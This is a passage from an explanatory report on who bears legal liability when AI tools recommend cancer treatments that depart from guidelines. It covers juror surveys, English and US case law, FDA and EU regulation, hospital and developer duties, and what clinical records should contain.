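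| AI recommends | Right for her? | Doctor | Dose she gets | Result | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Accepts | Standard | Good | None |
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejects | Nonstandard | Harm | Likely |
| Standard dose | No | Accepts | Standard | Harm | Unlikely |
| Standard dose | No | Rejects | Nonstandard | Good | None |
| Nonstandard dose | Yes | Accepts | Nonstandard | Good | None |
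| Nonstandard dose | Yes | Rejects | Standard | Harm | Unlikely |
| Nonstandard dose | No | Accepts | Nonstandard | Harm | Likely |
| Nonstandard dose | No | Rejects | Standard | Good | None |

In four of the eight combinations, the patient is not injured, so there is no claim. In the other four, the doctor is probably liable if the dose was nonstandard, even if the AI recommended it, and probably not liable if the dose was standard, whatever the AI recommended.

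A doctor who cares only about liability should give the standard dose every time, agreeing with the AI when it recommends that dose and ignoring it otherwise. Price, Gerke and Cohen therefore concluded that the law gives doctors an incentive to use AI only to confirm decisions. MedTech Dive reported their warning that patients could then miss the benefit of an AI that outperforms doctors.

An invented example shows how large that loss could be. Suppose the AI recommends a nonstandard dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If doctors accept all of its advice, 20 patients are harmed, and each has a plausible claim. If doctors reject all of it, 80 patients are harmed, but hardly any of them could win a case. Rejecting the advice harms four times as many people but is legally much safer, and it would still be safer if the AI were right about 99 of the 100.

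Confirming decisions has some value, since a tool can help a non-specialist find the standard treatment faster. But a guideline can do much of that without AI, and an outcome-predicting tool is useful mainly because its recommendations sometimes differ from the guideline's.

For simplicity, the scheme assumes that each patient has one right dose and one wrong one, and that everyone agrees which is standard. Real cancer patients often have several acceptable treatments, and most oncologists would defend many departures from the standard, such as a lower dose for a patient with failing kidneys. That kind of departure may carry little legal risk if the clinician can explain it.

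If competent doctors come to rely on a tool, following it may become part of the standard of care and serve as a defense. Price, Gerke and Cohen thought doctors might eventually face liability for rejecting nonstandard advice that was correct. Doctors will probably be protected for accepting such advice before they become liable for rejecting it, because the respectable-minority rule could cover early users of a tool while still covering colleagues who keep to the older practice.

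### How potential jurors judged the same doctor

Tobia and colleagues tested this analysis on potential jurors. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of US adults, aiming for 2,000. Each participant read one version of the story, which said that the AI system had all the necessary regulatory approvals. The patient was harmed in every version, so the survey left out the four combinations that end well. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means the participant judged the physician less liable.

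Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the survey with US adults in 2023, as part of the project that also included the German physicians described earlier. The table shows both results alongside the legal analysis.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | Liability in the 2019 analysis | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | Unlikely | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | Likely | 5.09 | 5.16 |
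| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | Unlikely | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | Likely | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, the doctor who accepted standard advice was rated 1.9 points higher than the doctor who rejected it, a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.14). When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor who overruled it and gave the standard dose was rated about half a point lower than the doctor who followed it. Lawyers applying the 2019 analysis would have expected the doctor who gave the standard dose to be rated higher.

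In the 2020 averages, following the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave (5.77 − 4.55, and 5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it (5.77 − 5.09, and 4.55 − 3.87). A doctor who rejected nonstandard advice therefore gained 0.68 points for giving the standard dose but lost 1.22 for overruling the AI, ending up 0.54 points worse off than one who accepted the advice.

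Tobia and colleagues checked whether these averages came from two groups, one that cared only about the AI and another that cared only about standard care, and found no such split. The ratings formed a single cluster in each version of the story, and 77% of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint of the scale.

Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, 693 failed comprehension checks on the story. The analysis covered 1,356 people, including 401 who judged the doctor who accepted standard advice but only 284 who judged the one who rejected nonstandard advice. If each group started with about 515 people, the exclusions removed roughly 22% of the first and 45% of the second. Such uneven losses can distort a comparison, but Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold when they include everyone.

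In 2023, following the AI added 0.42 points and giving the standard dose added 0.29, both less than half the earlier figures. The doctor who accepted nonstandard advice scored only 0.13 points higher than the one who rejected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results don't support Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. However, the two surveys worded the question slightly differently, so the change may not reflect a shift in attitudes.

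Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed German adults, who gave more weight to the standard dose (about 0.3 points on average) than to following the AI (about 0.2). However, lay opinion matters less to the outcome of a case in Germany, because judges there routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. The German physicians' ratings are therefore more relevant. Those physicians thought that accepting the nonstandard dose was as reasonable as accepting the standard one, but they worked at academic hospitals and may have had less experience of court work than the experts whom judges appoint.

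All of these numbers come from participants' judgments of a fictional physician. They don't measure what real physicians do with nonstandard advice, or what the participants would want their own doctor to do.

### From survey answers to court cases

Price, Gerke and Cohen thought the 2020 survey was well designed, but they gave several reasons why a real case might end differently. Very few civil cases reach a jury, because most settle and a judge can end others early if no reasonable juror could find for the patient. The doctor who rejected the AI's nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose received the second-lowest rating from survey participants, but if nobody disputed that the dose was standard, a judge would probably decide for the doctor before any juror heard the case.

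This reply is strongest for doctors who reject nonstandard advice. A doctor who accepted a harmful nonstandard dose couldn't count on a judge to end the case early, so jurors' sympathy would matter more. The patient's lawyer would presumably call an expert to testify that no competent oncologist gives five times the usual dose. The doctor would need an expert to testify that competent oncologists follow this AI system, and in most places such an expert would currently be hard to find.

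Jurors also hear instructions from a judge and argue with one another before reaching a verdict, while the survey participants answered alone. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they left out expert testimony. The participants also didn't have to consider whether the dose had caused the harm, because the story stated the cause. Attitudes like theirs could still affect cases that never reach trial, since lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do.

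Court rulings would be better evidence than surveys, but there seem to be few or none. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that no documented US malpractice case had yet centered on AI. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements, and lawsuits over recent injuries can take years to reach judgment. Srivastava thinks physicians currently bear the biggest risk and could face criticism both for ignoring a tool their peers use and for relying on one too heavily.

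Some insurers have begun to add terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting coverage to FDA-approved uses. A clinician who followed a nonstandard recommendation from an unapproved tool might then have to fight a liability claim without insurance.

In focus groups held by Gerke's team, 18 surgeons from the US and the European Union generally accepted that they remained responsible when they used AI. They didn't consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become part of it. Some wanted to share the liability if they had followed an AI's instructions properly, but most doubted that manufacturers would pay much unless the product had a clear defect. Developers and hospitals also have legal duties of their own. Eighteen people are too few to show how common these views are, and surgeons who make decisions in the operating room may think differently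 from oncologists who have days to choose a drug.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

More recent mock-juror studies come from radiology. They involve diagnosis rather than treatment, but they show how people judge a doctor who overrules an AI that turns out to be right.

In a study published in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025, participants considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to blame the radiologist if an AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* When the AI had also missed a brain bleed, participants sided with the patient about half the time. That fell to about a third when they learned the AI's false omission rate, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports. This rate is the share of the AI's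 "normal" results that are wrong:

false omission rate = abnormal scans the AI called normal / all scans the AI called normal

If an AI calls 1,000 scans normal and 10 of them contain a bleed, its error rate for scans it calls normal is 1%. People who were given error rates also judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly. A defense lawyer in a cancer treatment case would struggle to produce a comparable number, because nobody can look at a scan and see which chemotherapy would have worked. The closest figure would be something like the share of Watson's options that the Bangkok panel rejected, which depends on one hospital's practices.

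Much of the same team then varied how the radiologist worked with the AI, in an experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. All 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. The radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, in one version, and both before and after in the other.

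Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. Penn State says the first group was almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but these percentages give a relative difference of about 40%. If the groups were the same size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second look would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

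The closest equivalent in cancer treatment is the procedure in Mainz, where the tumor board reached a decision before it saw the models' advice. A board that works this way can show that it considered the case twice. The comparison is limited because the radiologist in the story had missed something that was there, while an oncologist who rejects nonstandard advice can usually point to a guideline that supports the treatment they gave.

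These results also give doctors a reason to defer to an AI they disagree with. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree, because disagreeing will count against them in court if they are wrong. Patients then go through unnecessary scans and worry.

According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), a physician who consults an AI in a very uncertain case and then departs from its advice may face legal risk if something goes wrong. Some doctors may therefore choose not to consult one.

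Dai makes this point himself, and wants doctors, lawyers, patient advocates and developers to rework the liability rules together. This worry gives doctors a reason to use the tool in easy cases, where its recommendation will probably match their own, and to avoid it in hard cases, where a second opinion would be most useful.

### English law and the duty to defer

English courts defer more to professional opinion. In *Bolam*, a 1957 case, a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraints. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to use them, and the court found no negligence, because a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion isn't negligent. In 1997, *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

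The *Bolam* test resembles the American respectable-minority rule, but judges rather than juries apply it, so surveys of lay opinion have little bearing on English cases. Guidelines also have a clearer role in England. A doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) ordinarily has strong evidence of reasonable practice, and one who departs from established protocols needs to explain why.

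An English doctor who rejects a tool's nonstandard advice and follows NICE therefore has a strong defence, much as in the US. Under *Bolitho*, the patient has a small chance of winning by arguing that new evidence had made the accepted practice illogical. A doctor who accepts nonstandard advice has to show that responsible colleagues would have done the same, or give a good reason why this patient needed something different.

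#### Whether a better tool changes the duty

If a tool is right more often than doctors, it may seem negligent to overrule it. Some legal scholars expect courts to require the use of machines that are demonstrably better at diagnosis. Berz argues that statistical superiority alone creates no such duty, for several connected reasons:

- Courts ask whether a decision was reasonable when the doctor made it, not whether it was the best one in hindsight.
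- A tool that beats the average doctor may not beat this doctor, or may not do so for this kind of patient.
- The doctor usually can't check. Developers seldom publish comparisons with individual clinicians, and a regulator's approval of software gives less assurance than its approval of a drug.
- A tool can improve results overall while doing worse for patients who are rare in its training data.

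The argument about individual doctors weakens as tools improve. Berz cites a study in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors. Most doctors would do better to defer to such a system, and few can be sure they are among the other 15%.

Discretion can also reduce accuracy. In the dermatology experiment, the physicians would have scored higher by copying all of CORA's answers, so a duty to defer would have improved accuracy there.

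But those physicians didn't know beforehand how accurate CORA would be, and Berz's argument rests largely on that kind of ignorance. This ignorance is even harder to overcome in cancer treatment, where researchers can rarely establish which choice was right. Always deferring to Watson in Bangkok would have increased the number of unacceptable treatments. A court that imposed a general duty to defer would have needed a way to distinguish tools like CORA from tools like Watson.

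Berz proposes that a duty to follow a tool's advice can arise only if the tool has regulatory approval, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A doctor who then departs from the advice should have to explain why. A difference between the patient and those the tool was designed for would be a sufficient reason, but a vague unease about AI would not.

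Under these conditions, a clinician would have more to explain after ignoring OncoDoc2, which shows the path from the patient's details to the treatment, than after ignoring a neural network that gives only two survival percentages. Berz also expects doctors to engage with a validated tool's confident advice when it is "consistent with prevailing standards". A nonstandard recommendation isn't, so the case for a duty to follow one is weaker still. Berz covers diagnostic systems but not generative models, so applying the argument to LLMs that plan cancer treatment extends it.

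#### Accepting advice without checking it

According to Berz, following an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable, but a doctor may be negligent to use a tool outside its intended purpose, trust one known to give inconsistent answers, or ignore other evidence that contradicts it. The doctor may also have a duty to investigate further when the tool gives no understandable reason and the consequences are grave, as they surely would be with a fivefold dose of chemotherapy.

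Asking the patient to choose, as the largest group of US oncologists in the earlier survey said they would, doesn't remove the problem. Doctors in England have to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about the alternatives. Discussing both regimens can satisfy that duty, but it doesn't settle whether offering the nonstandard one was reasonable. Berz also doubts that patients can judge fairly between a doctor and an algorithm when they can't assess either, and suggests a second medical opinion for serious disagreements. In cancer care, a tumor board could give one.

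Whether a clinician accepts or rejects a recommendation, the outcome of a lawsuit may depend on the records. English courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep, and Berz thinks they could do the same when a hospital hasn't saved an AI's output. A lawyer may be unable to recreate an LLM's advice later. ChatGPT-5 often changed its recommendations for the same gynecologic cancer patient, so a clinician who rejected its advice and kept no copy might be unable to prove what it was.

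## What do developers, hospitals and regulators answer for when a tool departs from guidelines?

Developers, hospitals and regulators all make decisions that affect a recommendation before a clinician sees it. The developer trains the tool, chooses its medical sources, and decides whether the display marks departures from a guideline. The hospital selects the tool, connects it to patient records, sets local preferences, installs updates and monitors the results. The regulator decides which tools need review before sale and what their developers must show. If a colon cancer tool omits the atezolizumab combination, the developer may have failed to update the rules, or the hospital may have failed to install the update.

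### Which tools the FDA reviews

In the US, software intended to help treat a disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which covers only software that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings and gene sequences.
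2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

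None of these conditions requires a recommendation to match a guideline, so a tool that recommends nonstandard treatments can still be exempt, depending on its inputs, its sources, how it presents options and how well it explains them.

The first condition rules out many drug-matching tools. If software reads a file of gene variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs, FDA treats it as a device. If a clinician types in the mutation found by an FDA-authorized lung cancer test and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test, the software can be exempt, even though the advice to the patient could be the same.

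For the second condition, FDA expects information to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", which include peer-reviewed literature as well as guidelines. Once the ATOMIC trial was published, a tool that recommended the atezolizumab combination could probably have met this condition, even if NCCN had not yet listed the combination. Watson for Oncology would be a harder case. FDA accepts reference information from accredited medical institutions, which might cover Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences, but it also expects scientific support, and the doctors who colored the bladder cancer options had little. In a March 2026 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) gave the example of software that fails the second condition because it bases a diagnosis on information nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. An LLM used alone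 would probably fail for the same reason.

The third condition allows a list of options, including a ranked one, but not a directive, so software that gives a single recommendation does not meet it. In January 2026, however, FDA said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for a revision of this size.

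FDA gives examples but no test for when only one option is appropriate. A nonstandard recommendation shown alone would have trouble qualifying if the guideline lists another treatment for that patient, because an expert panel has judged that treatment appropriate. The developer could avoid this by showing both. A tool that shows only one standard treatment can have the same problem. For example, the simplified colon cancer tree returned only chemotherapy plus atezolizumab, although NCCN still listed older options such as capecitabine.

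#### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth condition matters most for nonstandard advice, because the clinician can't look the treatment up in the guideline. FDA recommends that developers state the intended patients, the information the tool needs, how they built and tested it, and which data they used. The output should also show what is missing or uncertain for the individual patient. If the tool uses a guideline, the clinician should be able to see the guideline's date or version.

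Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in how much the developer discloses. One tool ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using outcomes reported in clinical studies. It meets the fourth condition because the clinician can read the full study reports, see which studies best match the patient, and check the drugs' warnings. The other ranks depression treatments similarly but withholds the full reports and doesn't identify the best-matching studies, so FDA treats it as a device.

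This condition lets clinicians check a recommendation, but it can't ensure that they check it well. In the dermatology experiment, physicians often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. FDA mentions automation bias in its guidance. It also considers urgent decisions unsuitable for the exemption because clinicians lack time to review the advice, but choosing a cancer drug is seldom that urgent.

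It is unclear whether tools that suggest off-label treatments are exempt. FDA's examples of software that lists cancer drugs involve approved drugs, usually for the patient's own type of cancer. The developer of a tool that suggested sorafenib maintenance for leukemia could cite the NCCN listing as an accepted source and would have a reasonable argument for exemption. The argument would be much weaker if the developer could cite only one small laboratory study. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

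An exempt tool can reach hospitals without FDA checking its recommendations, so an exemption doesn't mean that FDA has found the tool safe.

#### Generative AI

The FDA is still considering how to regulate generative AI products that count as medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the agency suggests evaluating these products somewhat as physicians are evaluated and credentialed. The level of scrutiny would depend on how independently a product acts and how much harm its errors could do. The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for more monitoring afterward.

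That trade would be risky for tools that choose cancer treatments. Monitoring could show how often a tool departs from guidelines, but would seldom show which departures hurt patients, because a wrong treatment is hard to recognize afterward.

The FDA received hundreds of comments on its approach to generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is convincing for a model's training and general accuracy, which a hospital can hardly inspect, but less so for errors that arise in a hospital's own records or settings.

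### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A tool that recommends chemotherapy could plausibly be class IIb or III.

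In all three classes, an independent organization called a notified body helps assess the product before it is sold. The developer has to support the tool's stated purpose with clinical evidence. If that purpose is to apply a national guideline, evidence that the tool applies it accurately may be much of what is needed. A developer who claims that the tool can identify patients who would do better with a different treatment has to support that claim too.

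An AI tool that needs a notified body's assessment is generally "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of these tools to manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible, including by helping users stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

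In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. The medical device rules apply in the meantime.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation, which is not the main subject of either set of rules above. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date and treats software as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

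Courts will ask whether the tool was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so a nonstandard recommendation isn't automatically a defect. A prediction tool might pass this test if it openly departs from guidelines, but fail if it labels the same treatment "guideline-recommended". A developer can also be liable for a defect that arises because it didn't supply a necessary safety update.

Under the directive, if a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume the tool is defective if the developer fails to comply. The developer can challenge that presumption. National law still governs claims against clinicians and hospitals for careless treatment, but a hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the developer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

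### Suing a developer or a hospital in the US

US patients have a less certain claim against the developer. They can argue that a product was poorly designed, had a manufacturing fault or lacked adequate warnings, but courts have often treated medical software as a service that supports the doctor's decision rather than as a product. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) describe the results as inconsistent. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient couldn't show how its failure had caused his injury. Another upheld a jury award against a developer whose software caused a catheter to keep burning heart tissue.

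In many states, a patient who blames the design also has to show that a workable alternative existed. If the tool didn't mark a departure from guidelines, the patient can easily point to Flatiron Assist, which already labels regimens that don't match NCCN's recommendations. It would be much harder to show that a different way of training a neural network would have produced the right advice for that patient.

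FDA review can protect a developer from these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims about the safety of a device that had gone through premarket approval, FDA's most demanding process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims about a device that FDA cleared because it was substantially equivalent to an existing one. As of 2024, nearly all AI devices on the US market had been cleared through this easier process. Exempt software gets no such protection because this part of the law covers only devices.

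#### Hospital negligence

A hospital can be liable for a clinician's mistake or for its own. Under vicarious liability, it is liable for the negligence of its employees, and sometimes of independent doctors who look to patients like employees. The patient must first show that the clinician was negligent, which is difficult if the clinician followed the guideline.

Hospitals can be separately liable for their own negligence if they fail to provide safe equipment, train staff to use it, or check a doctor's competence. Maliha and colleagues report that some legal experts would extend the duty to check competence to AI. In their example, a hospital with mainly older patients uses a blood pressure tool trained mostly on young, healthy people. The hospital might be liable if it didn't notice that guidelines recommend different treatment for older patients.

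A hospital could make the same kind of mistake by buying a cancer tool built on another country's guideline, such as the Japanese guideline that recommends bevacizumab for breast cancer.

It is unclear how much investigation courts will require of hospitals. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico court declined to hold a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants that a doctor had selected. The court left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants, but warned that such a duty might achieve little if hospitals only repeated FDA's work. That objection is weaker for exempt software, which FDA does not review. But a small hospital may be unable to test an LLM properly, whatever the law requires.

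In 2025 the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published guidance on LLMs in clinical practice. For tools that clinicians use, ESMO calls for formal validation, openness about limitations, and explicit human accountability for decisions. For systems that run in the background of a hospital's records, it calls for testing before use, continuous monitoring, and new validation when data sources or procedures change.

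This guidance isn't law, but a patient's lawyer could cite it against a hospital that replaced a tool's guideline files without testing the result. Human accountability is less useful for dividing blame because it applies to both the clinician who accepts a recommendation and the manager who approved the tool, even though they control different things.

### Contracts and other ways to share liability

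Developers and hospitals can decide in advance who will pay by agreeing to an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover some or all of the other's legal costs and damages. Maliha and colleagues point out that the terms depend on bargaining power, so a small practice may have to accept whatever a large vendor offers. These clauses generally don't stop an injured patient from suing either party.

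Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, accepts liability for injuries arising from the system and carries malpractice insurance. The maker of a cancer treatment tool might offer less, for example by covering only recommendations that the guideline lists or by requiring clinicians to verify every treatment independently. The hospital would then bear most of the cost of accepting nonstandard advice.

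Shifting liability to hospitals can also discourage them from using a good tool. Suppose a hospital's patients suffer 90 treatment injuries a year, and the hospital pays for 30 of them. A new tool would reduce the total to 50, but the vendor's contract would make the hospital pay for 40 of those. The hospital might reject the tool because it would have to pay for 10 more injuries a year, even though the tool would prevent 40.

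Maliha and colleagues discuss several broader reforms. The most modest, which requires no new law, is for hospitals and professional societies to test tools in prospective trials and vet them before use. Courts might eventually treat these practices as part of the standard of care. This would reward careful hospitals, but it would take time and would not help patients injured in the meantime.

Legislatures could instead create specialized bodies to decide AI claims, or a no-fault fund that compensates injured patients without deciding who was to blame. Florida's no-fault program for certain birth injuries collects fees from physicians and a charge for each birth. A fund for cancer tools could charge a fee for every patient whose case is run through a tool. If clinicians used the tools for 10,000 patients a year and 20 of those patients received $200,000 each, the fee would have to be $400,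 before administrative costs.

No-fault funds tend to compensate more people than lawsuits do, and they don't require tracing an error through software that nobody fully understands. But charging all developers a flat fee, however careful they are, would weaken their incentive to prevent errors. In Florida's no-fault program, disputes over which cases qualified also led to duplicate lawsuits and sometimes left hospitals liable for doctors' errors.

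Even without assigning blame, a cancer fund would also face the difficulty of deciding whether the treatment or the disease had injured the patient. It could cover only recognizable injuries, such as severe drug reactions, but patients whose cancer returned after inferior treatment would get nothing.

Maliha and colleagues suggest matching the liability system to the type of tool. Ordinary liability suits software that doesn't change by itself and whose reasoning people can inspect, such as a decision tree like OncoDoc2. Special arrangements make more sense for opaque software that keeps learning from new cases. Courts could require developers to test such software repeatedly, but it is hard to set a fair rule for how often. Many LLMs fall in between, because they are opaque but change only when someone updates the model or the software around it.

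### What a record needs to contain

All of these systems except a pure no-fault fund depend on knowing what the tool recommended and why the clinician accepted or rejected it. Existing records often don't show this. For example, the Dutch tumor board's departures on breast reconstruction were unexplained.

For *The Facilitators and Barriers of the Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support*, Kočo, Siebers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 breast cancer specialists at three other Dutch hospitals. Their boards record the reasons for departing from a guideline, but the notes can be very short. A nurse who had missed meetings sometimes couldn't tell from the notes how the board had reached its decision. Participants said a tool could make decisions clearer by always recording the guideline's advice beside the board's.

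Some participants also worried that the tool would fall behind guideline updates, and one thought it might discourage justified departures. The participants were responding to a description of a tool, not using a working one, so the interviews don't show whether side-by-side records would be better.

A record that could help assign responsibility would need at least the following:

| Item | What it helps establish |
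|---|---|
| Tool and guideline versions | Whether the software or its sources were out of date |
| Patient details the tool received | Whether it worked from correct information |
| Full recommendation, with labels and warnings | What the clinician could have known |
| Guideline status on that date | Whether the treatment was standard |
| Clinician's decision and reason | Whether the clinician used independent judgment |
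| What the patient was told | Whether the patient agreed to a known departure |

For an LLM, the version record has to include more than the model's name. Mondaq lists the underlying model, prompts, retrieval method and safety filters among the parts that can change. The hospital also has to save the LLM's answer. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for this purpose because patients may sue years after treatment.

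A treatment's status in a guideline can be more complicated than "listed" or "not listed". One oncologist told Kočo and colleagues that the guideline for breast cancer drugs consists mainly of phrases like "consider this" and "discuss with the patient". A useful record would show whether the guideline firmly recommends a treatment, offers it as an option, omits it, or doesn't cover the situation.

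A pathologist in the same study suggested that clinicians decide first and look at the tool's suggestion afterward, because they might otherwise get lazy and agree with the computer. If hospitals recorded what clinicians decided before and after they saw the suggestion, the record would show whether the tool had changed their minds. Most studies of adherence lack this data.

Detailed records take time to keep, and the Dutch specialists already complained about too many systems and unwanted pop-ups. A hospital could save the versions, inputs and output automatically and ask for a written reason only when the chosen treatment departs from the guideline or the tool's advice. Some clinicians would still write something vague or pick the quickest reason from a menu.

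#### One injury and three possible causes

Suppose a woman has had surgery for stage III colon cancer, and the laboratory reports that her tumor's mismatch repair is normal. The hospital's tool recommends chemotherapy plus the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab, a combination the guideline lists only for tumors with deficient repair. Her oncologist accepts the recommendation. The patient then develops severe inflammation of the heart, a rare but recognized side effect of this type of immunotherapy.

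The hospital's record might reveal any of three explanations:

| Invented record | Software error | Faulty data link | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | Normal repair | Normal repair | Normal repair |
| Result the tool received | Normal repair | Deficient repair | Normal repair |
| Label on the recommendation | "Listed in guideline" | "Listed in guideline" | "Not listed; one small study" |
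| Oncologist's reason | "Guideline treatment" | "Guideline treatment" | None |
| Patient told | "Standard treatment" | "Standard treatment" | "Standard treatment" |
| Who is mainly responsible | Developer | Hospital | Oncologist |

In the case of the software error, the tool received the right result but applied the guideline passage for the wrong group of patients. The developer controlled both that step and the false label. An investigator could test this explanation by rerunning the same version of the tool with the same information.

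In the case of the faulty data link, the tool's recommendation was correct for the information it received. Hospital staff had built the link between the tool and the laboratory system, and it changed "normal" to "deficient". If the developer had built the link, responsibility would probably shift to the developer, subject to its contract with the hospital.

In the case of the ignored warning, the display showed that the recommendation departed from guidelines and that the evidence for it was weak. The oncologist prescribed the drug anyway, recorded no reason and misinformed the patient. The developer might still have to defend recommending a treatment based on one small study, but the oncologist had enough information to reject the recommendation.

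A court might also assign the oncologist part of the blame in the first two cases, because the oncologist could have noticed the normal laboratory result. If the hospital had saved only the prescription, nobody could tell the three cases apart, and the patient would probably sue the oncologist and the hospital first.

Even a complete record would be less useful if the woman's cancer had returned instead, because causation would then be in doubt.

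### What patients should know

In all three versions, the patient believed she was getting standard treatment. Clinicians have to explain risks and alternatives, but the law is less settled on whether they must also say that software suggested the treatment. The AI Act requires organizations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. This duty covers the sensitive uses listed in the Act, not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

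Under ASCO's 2024 principles for AI in oncology, patients and clinicians should know when AI is used in clinical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Oncology* (Froicu, Creangă-Murariu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies, found gaps in patients' understanding of AI's role in their care and unclear accountability for AI-guided decisions.

The departure from the guideline probably matters more to a patient choosing a treatment than the software does. The woman with colon cancer needed to hear that the guideline did not list atezolizumab for her type of tumor, that chemotherapy alone was the usual treatment, and that her insurer might not pay for the added drug. She also needed to hear how strong the evidence for adding it was. If the oncologist had explained all this and recorded a sound reason for the choice, the patient might have suffered the same injury without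 anyone having been negligent. A note that said only "options discussed" would not show whether she had been told any of it.
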